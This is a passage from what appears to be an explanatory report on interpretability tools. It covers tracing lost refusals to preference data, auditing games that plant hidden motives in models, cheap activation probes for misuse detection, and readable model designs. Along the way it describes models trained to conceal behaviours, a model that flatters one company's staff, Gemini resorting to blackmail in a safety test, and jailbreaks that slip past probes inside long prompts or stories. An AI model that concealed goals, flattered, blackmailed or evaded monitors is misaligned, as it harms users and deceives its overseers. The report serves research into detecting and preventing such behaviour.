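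5. Discard any result that points in opposite directions in the two halves of the data.

As an invented example, suppose that among pairs about fictional crimes, a "compliance" concept appears only in the winning answer in 50% of cases and only in the losing answer in 10%, a difference of 40 percentage points. If the difference in other pairs is 5 points, the method gives this group a score of 35 points. The subtraction matters because winning answers may be longer, which makes almost any concept more likely to appear in them.

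The researchers then trained the model and compared its answers before and after. The predictions matched the changes with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. A second version of the method, which looked for effects on particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

The 0.9 score is less impressive than it looks, because the test prompts came from Dolci itself and the researchers measured the changes with the same kind of features they had used to make the predictions. It shows that they could predict changes in features of this kind, but not that users would notice the difference.

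### Tracing the lost refusals

The tests of refusals are better evidence, because they used standard sets of harmful requests. The method had predicted that Dolci would teach the model to comply with some harmful requests, and after preference training the model did. Bhalla and colleagues found the same drop in refusals in two Olmo models and in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The training also had a benefit, because it reduced refusals of harmless requests.

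The researchers traced part of the loss to individual training pairs. In one, the prompt set up a fictional world without ethics and asked the model, as a rogue AI, to find a drug dealer. The preferred answer played along and the other refused. When someone asked, supposedly for a thriller, how a character had made a handgun fully automatic, the model refused before training on such pairs but tried to help afterward.

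One repair was to remove the suspect pairs. Another, reward shaping, keeps them but subtracts the unwanted concept from the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × concept score

To continue the example of the model that complied 20% of the time before training, suppose that the compliance concept has a score of 0.8 and accounts for that much of the 1-point advantage. The outcome depends on λ, which the developer chooses:

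| λ | Remaining advantage of complying | Compliance after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no repair) | 1.0 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 23% |
| 2 | −0.6 | 12% |

With λ at 2, the model ends up safer than it started, whereas removing pairs can only stop it from learning the fault. In the experiments, reward shaping was the only repair that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing needless refusals. Goodfire's web article promises a performance gain similar to ordinary preference training's, while the paper reports more cautiously that the repaired models kept "much of" the gain.

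Other repairs worked less well. The method had found that Dolci taught models to invent web links on sensitive topics, flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions, recognise which benchmark a question came from, and write dubious fan fiction. One group of stories was about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond, a subject developers would be unlikely to test for. The best repair reduced all four faults on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. Attempts to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, often changed the use of emojis and tables too.

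As a check, the researchers also planted a fault. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts to mention goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half its answers. All four repairs they tried reduced this. But a planted fault is easier to repair than a natural one, because the researchers know what they are looking for.

The study depended on Ai2's openness, because Goodfire needed the individual preferred and rejected answers, copies of the model saved before and after each stage, the training recipes and the tests (Ai2, 2026). A large developer has all of this for its own models, but a company that rents its model usually couldn't trace the lost refusals.

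### Would reading the data have been enough?

A developer could also ask an AI model to read the training examples and pick out the harmful ones. Goodfire argues that this approach relies on guessing what the model being trained will learn, whereas its own method measures it. Rosser and Lee compared several ways of finding the examples that cause a fault, though in supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training.

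They first built a test with a known answer by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the risky advice makes a model behave badly in general. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove before retraining.

| Method | Share of removed examples that were risky advice | Bad behaviour after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
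| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Estimating each example's influence from the training mathematics | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparing activations before and after training | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a small classifier that reads activations) | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| AI model reading the text | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The AI reader performed best without looking inside the model, although Rosser and Lee note that probes are much cheaper. Its task was also easy, because risky financial advice can be recognised just by reading it.

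Rosser and Lee then tried the methods on habits Olmo 3 had picked up naturally, such as telling people that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained such phrases, yet removing the 10% of documents that seemed most responsible reduced the habit no more than removing documents at random. Training on coding problems alone still produced many of the habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned a whole assistant personality, and that almost any fine-tuning brings it out.

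The exception was refusal, which fell when Rosser and Lee removed the suspect examples and returned when they put them back. Goodfire's best result concerns this same behaviour, the only one that Rosser and Lee could also control through the data. That makes the result more credible but gives less reason to expect the same success with other faults. Rosser and Lee used a shortened version of Olmo's training with 25,000 examples, so the full version might respond differently.

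### Searching for a planted flaw

Traced examples are useful only if someone has noticed a fault or knows which dataset to suspect. Anthropic has tested a harder situation, in which investigators know only that something may be wrong. It trained a version of its small model Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Investigators succeeded if they found the motive.

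Anthropic first gave this exercise to teams of human researchers. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, their results are hard to generalise from because people differ in skill and nobody can repeat the exercise without knowing the answer. In 2025 the company therefore repeated the exercise with AI agents. A single agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the motive 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to finding the motive. However, it had used the same exercise to develop the agents, which may have inflated their scores.

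The interpretability tools had helped by leading investigators to the suspicious training data. In 2026 Anthropic tested whether a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, could reveal the motive without that data. One altered copy of the language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that investigators found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% of the time without it, so most attempts still failed.

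A broader test showed less benefit from examining a model's internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tools, which only questioned the model in more varied ways, raised this above 50%.

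One of the planted behaviours shows why questioning can work so well. The model lavishly praised people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, so an ordinary conversation revealed nothing. A questioning tool asked the model to write messages that a user might send, and some of them introduced the user as an Anthropic researcher. When the tool sent these back as if from a real user, the model responded with flattery.

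Tools that read activations gave mixed results and helped mainly with the easier models, but they sometimes revealed problems that chat alone did not. On one group of models that quietly argued against regulating AI, the investigator never succeeded by chat alone but succeeded 88% of the time with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In other cases the tool's output contained the clue, but the investigator overlooked it among irrelevant findings or gave up on the tool after a few tries.

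### When the tools added nothing

Both exercises used planted flaws, whereas *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour that arose by itself. For example, a model made a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, and the researchers could check this by changing the prompt and collecting 30 new answers.

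The researchers then asked AI models to predict the results of thousands of such changes. Some saw only the transcript, while others could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three model families, even after the researchers tried to get the predictors to use the tools better. The tools' output usually described both the odd behaviour and the feature of the prompt, which were already visible in the transcript, but it almost never showed that the feature had caused the behaviour.

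This negative result deserves particular weight because three of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which uses such tools in its safety reports. Karvonen and colleagues write that most case studies in those reports don't compare the tools with simply reading the transcript, so readers can't tell how much the tools added. They still think the tools may help with more sophisticated behaviour, such as code written to fool a grader, and with beliefs that a model doesn't put into words. They recommend treating causal explanations from the tools as suggestive until confirmed by experiment.

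### Faults in commercial models

The clearest commercial case comes from Claude Opus 4.6, early versions of which sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) read descriptions of the model's activations during one such conversation. The word "Russian" appeared in the descriptions well before the user mentioned vodka, the only plausible hint in the prompt. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The same pattern appeared in four other conversations, each with a different language.

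The model seemed to be searching for signs of the user's "real" native language, so the researchers suspected that somebody had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They looked for such examples in the training data and found them.

The inspection tool gave the researchers the right idea, and the data confirmed it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't say how long the search took, or would have taken without the tool. A simple program that flags prompts answered in a different language would probably have found the same examples, if anyone had thought to run it. The descriptions also contain many false details, so researchers have to look for recurring themes and check them in other ways, which takes staff time.

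OpenAI found a comparable fault without reading activations. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff traced the habit by counting words. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. An AI coding agent then helped staff compare training outputs that mentioned the creatures with those that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for being nerdy favoured the outputs with the creatures. Other parts of the training had spread the habit to users who had never chosen the personality.

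OpenAI's diagnosis was solid, but it came after training of GPT-5.5 had begun. The new model therefore had the habit too, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to suppress it. The goblins Goodfire planted refer to this episode, but Goodfire tested its method on preference pairs, whereas OpenAI's fault came from rewarding outputs the model produced during training. Goodfire still only plans to cover that kind of training, so it hasn't shown that its method would have caught the goblins in time.

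Google DeepMind's interpretability team diagnosed two faults in Gemini 3 Flash without looking inside the model. Gemini sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in an artificial safety test. The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data and trained Gemini's base model on them several times, using answers written by different models. Both faults returned when the answers came from another Gemini model, but not when the team used Olmo's original answers.

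The team narrowed the date problem to 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts removed the confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect, because the model learned the same habit from the remaining Gemini answers. A developer who only deleted the suspect examples would have paid for another training run without fixing the fault. The method is itself expensive because the team has to retrain the model to test each guess.

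### What the tools cost

Goodfire sells its methods through Silico, a platform in which an AI agent plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. Silico costs companies $1,000 per user per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, while projects staffed by Goodfire's engineers can easily cost more than $1 million. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises interventions at about a ninetieth of the cost of using an AI judge, but that is a sales claim about a single project.

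At the $120 an hour used in the break-even example at the start, one Silico subscription pays for itself if it saves 100 hours of an engineer's time a year, not counting the time spent using it. A $1 million project would have to save more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work. None of the studies measured hours saved.

Computing costs vary widely between tools. The influence estimates in Rosser and Lee's comparison took about two hours on eight H200 chips, or about $64 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour, though the method did little better than removing examples at random. Natural language autoencoders cost far more. Training one requires reinforcement learning on two copies of the language model, and the trained autoencoder produces hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it reads. At 300 per activation, reading all of a 10,000-word transcript would produce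 at least 3 million words or fragments. Anthropic calls this impractical for long transcripts and for large-scale monitoring during training. For one set of tests, its researchers instead sampled 50 points in each transcript.

No developer has published the cost of a preference-training run that went wrong, but a rough estimate is possible for open models. The estimate below assumes 260,000 pairs of answers, 1,000 word fragments per answer including the prompt, and chips running at 40% of their top speed. Training a model with 8 billion parameters would then take about 23 chip-hours, or $92, and one with 70 billion about 200 chip-hours, or $800. A year of Silico costs as much as 130 runs of the smaller model or 15 of the larger one. A developer could often afford to train, test and retrain models of this size, so the tools have to pay for themselves by saving staff time or catching faults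 that the tests miss.

The largest commercial models cost much more to train, and a fault found late can delay a launch. But the developer doesn't always have to retrain the model. OpenAI suppressed mentions of goblins in its coding product by adding a line of instructions, which cost almost nothing. An instruction works much less well when a model has stopped refusing harmful requests, because people who exploit that fault deliberately look for ways around the rules.

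## Classifiers that read a model's internal signals

Probes, the small classifiers that Rosser and Lee tried on training data, cost much less to run than an AI model that reads the text. This difference matters more once a product is on sale, because a developer might check its training data once but may want to check every user message, for example for requests to help with a cyberattack or for personal details that should stay private.

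### How a probe works and what it costs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each of its layers produces a list of activations for every token. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, the list contains 4,096 numbers. The simplest probe multiplies each number from one layer by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆ + b

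A probe is a logistic regression that takes a language model's activations as inputs, where a medical one might take a patient's age and temperature. To train it, engineers run labelled examples through the language model, perhaps 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, and adjust the probe's weights, but not the language model's, until the probe's scores separate the two groups.

Suppose the list had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and a constant b of −0.5. The score would be 0.6, which the formula from the pneumonia model turns into a probability of 65%. A simple probe scores a whole message by averaging over its tokens. Engineers choose a threshold, and the system blocks or double-checks any message that scores above it.

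The language model already computes its activations to write an answer, so the probe adds only about 4,096 multiplications per token. A second copy of the model reading the same text would need about 8 billion, one per parameter, which is roughly two million times as many.

If a service receives a million 500-token messages a day, a second model checking them would have to read each message plus its own instructions (say 300 tokens) and write a short verdict (10 tokens). At assumed prices of $0.25 per million tokens read and $2 per million written, reading would cost $200 a day and writing $20, or about $80,000 a year in total. The probe would need about 2 trillion multiplications a day, which a modern AI chip can do in less than a second. At the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that costs about a tenth of a cent a day.

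McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) measured a similar gap in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes were built to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models while using about a millionth of the computation. But when the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the serious ones and the best language model caught 55%.

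In the imaginary service, a false alarm rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 wrongly flagged messages a day. Spending a minute on each would take staff 167 hours a day and cost far more than the second model. It is cheaper to let the probe decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a language model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this combination made slightly fewer errors than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google now uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

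Anthropic has published the clearest figure for savings in a commercial product. Its earlier safeguard against misuse used separate classifiers and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run its models. The replacement, which uses a probe for the first check, adds about 1%, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. A hypothetical company that spends $100 million a year on running its models would save nearly $23 million from the same change. The saving is large partly because the old safeguard used so much computing. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, so a company already using a classifier that small would save much less.

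### Rakuten's detector of personal information

The Japanese internet company Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before passing them to the companies that supply its models. It worked with Goodfire to build a detector for this information, and the two companies describe the project in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. The detector had to be cheap enough to run on every message, work in Japanese and English, and miss as little as possible. To protect customers' privacy, Goodfire trained it entirely on artificial messages and never had access to the real ones.

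The detector reads the activations of a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model. Goodfire compared several ways of using them:

- a probe on the raw activations
- a probe on the 32,768 features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from the activations
- "attention" probes, which learn which tokens to give more weight, on either kind of input
- DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task, with no probe

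The most important measure was recall, the share of personal details that the detector finds. On Rakuten's real messages, the sparse autoencoder probe had higher recall than the other probes. It matched DeBERTa when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, but DeBERTa did better when covering half of them was enough.

For the comparison with language models, Goodfire used the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of detections that are correct. The probe scored 96%, which means its recall must have been at least 92%. How good a bargain it was depends on the alternative:

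| Alternative | Accuracy compared with the probe | Cost compared with the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Claude Opus 4.1 | Similar | About 500 times as much |
| Asking GPT-5 Mini | Similar | About 10 times as much |
| Asking the same Llama model | F1 of 51%, against 96% | Slightly more |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Equal or better recall | Not given, but the model is much smaller |

The 500-fold saving would matter only to a buyer who would otherwise have used Opus, and there was little reason to use Opus if GPT-5 Mini was about as accurate. The realistic saving is therefore 10-fold, although Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a sales page, gives a range of 15 to 500. Compared with DeBERTa, there may have been no saving. Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is sometimes the better choice, but argues that once a company is running the extra Llama model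 for probes, it can add detectors for other things at almost no cost and without affecting the existing ones.

The extra model is also why the saving was far less than a millionfold. In the imaginary service, if a small model costs $0.05 per million tokens, reading the messages with it costs $25 a day, compared with $220 for the language model judge. The probe would save about $71,000 a year. A $1 million project, which is what Goodfire's larger ones can cost, would take 14 years to pay for itself. With 20 million messages a day, it would take about eight months.

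Companies also sell probes for monitoring AI agents. Goodfire's *our series b* lists monitors for deployed models among the company's products. The company's prices are those already given for Silico and its staffed projects.

### Google DeepMind's test of nameable features

Goodfire was surprised that the sparse autoencoder helped, because most earlier studies had found the opposite. The best known is a March 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues write that they and much of their field had put great effort into sparse autoencoders without knowing how well they worked. They tested the autoencoders on detecting harmful requests, a task that people cared about for other reasons.

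The team trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to Google's Gemma 2 9B model, then tested them on prompts from other sources, including some with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The researchers expected a probe that used a few nameable features to do well on these tests, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

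The ordinary probe had an AUC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

One reason is that a sparse autoencoder loses information. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the autoencoder's features and trained an ordinary probe on them, the probe's AUC on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05.

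Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. They planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and what changes inside a model during further training. They based the decision on their own disappointing results and those of several other studies. For example, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simpler methods. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that promising early results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough method for comparison.

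Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result was different, including the large gap between artificial and real messages, the need to label each token, and the Japanese text, which Llama handles less well. On English text alone, its raw-activation probe did better. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the notes to a podcast interview with two Goodfire employees, lists personal information among the tasks on which sparse autoencoder features sometimes do worse than raw activations. Rakuten's result may not hold for a buyer's own data.

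### Does the product need interpretability?

The cheapest version of this product requires very little understanding of the model. Nobody can learn what the model treats as harmful by reading the probe's 4,096 weights, and the probe saves just as much money if nobody tries to interpret them. Even Rakuten's detector, which uses features that people can name, passes them to a random forest, one of the opaque methods that Caruana and colleagues compared with their readable pneumonia model.

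Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who replied to the DeepMind post, argues that a probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability. On that view, the success of probes is bad news for the whole field, not just for sparse autoencoders, because it shows that a useful task can be done without interpretability. Either way, the money probes save is poor evidence that companies will pay to understand their models.

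Named features can still help people find mistakes in their data. In an early version of DeepMind's experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the data, found that only the harmless prompts included questions, and corrected this before training the final probes. Part of the ordinary probe's excellent score was therefore due to the features, even though it outperformed the method that used them. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could also find such patterns with simpler methods.

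Marks sees more value in removing a known fault when nobody has the data to train it away. Suppose a model that guesses people's professions from their biographies relies on their gender, and in the training data almost all the nurses are women and almost all the professors are men. An ordinary probe can't separate gender from profession, but a person who can read the features could switch off the ones about gender. Marks and colleagues had done this successfully, but deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed but still thinks the approach could work where no such shortcut exists. Another commenter doubted that the problem would often arise in practice, because a company willing to pay for interpretability could usually pay to collect better data instead.

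Goodfire makes the more modest claim that nameable features can help a customer check that a detector responds to personal information rather than to an accidental pattern in the training data. It says its early checks were encouraging but hasn't published them.

### Access, updates and unfamiliar inputs

A company that can't read the activations of the model it rents can run a second, open model and read its activations instead, as Rakuten did, but then it has to pay for that second model. Companies that run their own models therefore save the most.

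Those companies also have to maintain their probes. A different model has different activations, so it needs a new probe, and even an update to the same model can make the old one unreliable. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested this on two small open models. Storing the parameters less precisely, a common way to cut running costs, lowered the probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of tests. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Across all the updates, 57% of these probes lost at least 0.05, and 28% ended up with an AUC below 0.70.

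Faulty probes may be easy to repair. Duan found that the information was usually still in the activations but in a slightly different form, and an automatic adjustment that needed no newly labelled examples fixed all 111 faulty probes on which Duan tried it. But *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites a study in which a similar adjustment sometimes made a probe worse. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes designed to survive updates, and one version held up better than ordinary probes on a small model but worse on a larger one. A company should therefore budget for staff to retest its probes after every fine-tuning. Rakuten has an advantage here because it can update its main model without changing the separate model that its detector reads.

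Probes can also fail when the model stays the same but the messages change. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts, and then tried other kinds. The table shows the share of attacks that each method missed:

| Method | Short prompts | Very long prompts | Attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 14% | 99% | 48% |
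| Redesigned probe | 9% | 3% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 9% | 6% | 21% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages over every token. A harmful request of 100 tokens hidden in 900,000 tokens of code makes up about 1/9,000 of the average. The redesigned probe scores every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest score. Training another type of probe directly on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The redesign helped much less with attacks disguised as stories, and the language model missed half as many of these as the redesigned probe did.

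## Language models built to be readable

Probes, sparse autoencoders and other inspection tools work on models that were not designed to be readable. A few groups have instead tried to build language models whose inner workings people can follow, as they can with glass-box models for tabular data. The main obstacle is that a single neuron in an ordinary language model often responds to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

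The usual explanation is superposition, the packing of more concepts into a network than it has neurons. As a simple example, two neurons can hold three concepts like this:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Suppose a later part of the network detects French from the value of neuron 1. That value is 1 for French text and −0.5 for text about cooking or football, which the network can treat as zero. The method fails only when concepts occur together. A French recipe, for example, produces 0.5 instead of 1. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so the network can represent a third concept with only a small loss of precision. But a person studying neuron 1 finds that it responds to all three concepts. If networks depend on this trick, a design that prevents it should make them perform worse.

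### Anthropic's activation function

Anthropic tried such a design in 2022 by changing the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual formula with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest number taking most of the total. If one neuron has an input of 4 and three others have 0, the 4 survives almost unchanged. If four neurons each have an input of 1, each output shrinks to a quarter. The formula therefore favours concepts that have a neuron to themselves.

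On its own, the change made neurons much easier to read, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales a layer's outputs, eliminated this loss. In models of up to 50 billion parameters, the new design performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

To measure readability, evaluators spent a minute or two on each of 600 neurons without knowing which design it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one idea explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with up to 40 layers, the readable design raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. That difference could easily be chance, since evaluators saw only 60 neurons from each design at that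 size.

LayerNorm had probably restored some of what the new formula suppressed, so the gain probably had a drawback after all. When a concept is spread over many neurons and nothing stronger is present, LayerNorm's rescaling can bring the concept's shrunken signals back to a useful size. Elhage and colleagues examined a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the rescaling, many of its weaker responses were to unrelated texts. The evaluators had looked only at strong responses, so they couldn't have noticed this. The researchers later added a warning that their measure was a poor guide for designing models.

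They wrote that they cared so much about performance because asking a company to spend millions of dollars more to train an equally good model seemed "a tough sell", even if interpretability improved dramatically.

### Removing most of the connections

OpenAI's researchers accepted a much larger loss of efficiency in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights, the parameters that connect one part of the network to another, to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated tasks.

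The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model had to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The model does this as follows:

1. Near the start of the network, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another gives a positive signal for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
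2. In a later layer, an attention head, the part of a transformer that looks back at earlier text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from that position to the end of the text.
4. A positive signal makes the model write a double mark, and a negative one makes it write a single mark.

The whole mechanism uses only nine connections. The model could still do the tasks when the researchers froze everything outside circuits like this one at its average value, but it did them badly when they disabled only the circuits. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

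Reading another circuit revealed a fault. To detect whether a list sits inside another list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give only 0.02. The researchers predicted that very long lists would cause the model to make mistakes, and they did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability, so the readable model helped find a fault in models whose circuits nobody had studied. A tester might have found the fault by trying long lists, but would first have needed a reason to try them.

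A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

### A hundred to a thousand times the computing

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Imagine a company that spends $10 million training an ordinary model and $20 million a year running it (invented figures). A weight-sparse equivalent would cost $1 billion to $10 billion to train and $2 billion to $20 billion a year to run, which is more than the company could plausibly save on debugging.

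Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's work on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. At $120 an hour, explaining one choice between two answers costs about $960. Gao and colleagues also haven't managed to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

They suggest engineering improvements such as reviving neurons that stop working during training, writing software that handles scattered zeros better, and combining sparse weights with "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. But they don't expect sparse models ever to become as efficient as ordinary ones, so they also propose two uses that don't involve selling the models.

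One plan is to build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for mechanisms that also occur in larger ordinary models. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* similarly argues that an interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about making an interpretable GPT-2. The plan's expense is a research cost, and other developers could use the findings for free, as they did with induction heads.

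The other proposal is closer to a product. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside a small ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

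A developer could use this method to build a sparse, readable copy of one important behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, and inspect that copy while customers continued to use the ordinary model. The cost would depend on how narrow the behaviour was. So far the researchers have tried the method only on models with four layers.

### Guide Labs' named concepts

The start-up Guide Labs says a readable language model doesn't have to be so expensive. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced an 8-billion-parameter model that the company says can trace anything it writes to parts of the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data.

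An ordinary model turns the activations of its last layer directly into scores for possible words. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes an extra stage, the concept module, which every prediction has to pass through. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers, in which the model is considering the word "court":

| Contribution | Points for "court" |
|---|---|
| Concept: law | +2.0 |
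| Concept: tennis | +0.3 |
| Correction | +0.1 |
| **Total** | **+2.4** |

If an engineer switches off the law concept, the score falls to 0.4 and the model will probably choose another word. The correction is needed because named concepts don't capture everything in the activations. Guide Labs calls it small in its software notes. That claim is worth checking because small signals in Anthropic's experiment turned out to carry information that nobody had seen.

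Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens and says it performs "within range of" models trained on two to seven times as much data, or about 2.7 to 9.5 trillion tokens. That would be a good result, but "within range" could still mean worse, and models from different developers differ in much more than the amount of data. Measuring how the concept module affects performance would require training two models on the same data, one with the module and one without. Outsiders can run Steerling-8B, but they can't easily make this comparison because Guide Labs didn't release the training code.

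Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) disputes the assumption that interpretability is "a tax" on performance. The company trained models using a 1,000-fold range of computing and reports that larger ones were both more capable and more interpretable. But ordinary models also become more capable as they grow, so this doesn't show that the gap between interpretable and ordinary models is small. OpenAI's sparse models also became more capable and more interpretable when researchers made them larger without adding non-zero weights, but they still needed at least 100 times as much computing as comparable ordinary models.

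Guide Labs' commercial argument is that its model is cheaper to repair. *Alignment Without Retraining* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes how engineers can identify the concepts behind a harmful answer and suppress them while the model is running. In its example, this steers the model away from giving instructions for explosive devices. The company says such controls can replace thousands of safety training examples.

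For a model this small, almost all of the saving would come from staff time, because a round of preference training for an 8-billion-parameter model costs about $92 in computing on the assumptions used earlier for Olmo's data. Suppressing a concept may also block harmless answers, such as one about the history of mining. It should be compared with the cheapest alternative, which is an ordinary model of the same size instructed to avoid the subject.

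Outside criticism has focused on whether the concepts mean what their labels suggest. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, describes the design as an ordinary diffusion model (one that fills in text over several passes) with a sparse autoencoder before the final step. Training appears to reward the model for matching its activations to labelled concepts. The post warns that such a model could look interpretable even if the concepts had no real effect on its decisions.

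Switching concepts off and measuring how the answers change tests this directly. Guide Labs' explosives example suggests that at least some concepts affect the answers, but one example can't show how common that is. If the post describes the design correctly, the layers before the concept module are as opaque as those of any other model. Engineers could see that "law" was active but not why, just as IDx-DR's engineers can see which lesion detector responded but not how it recognised the lesion.

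### Are ordinary models already readable?

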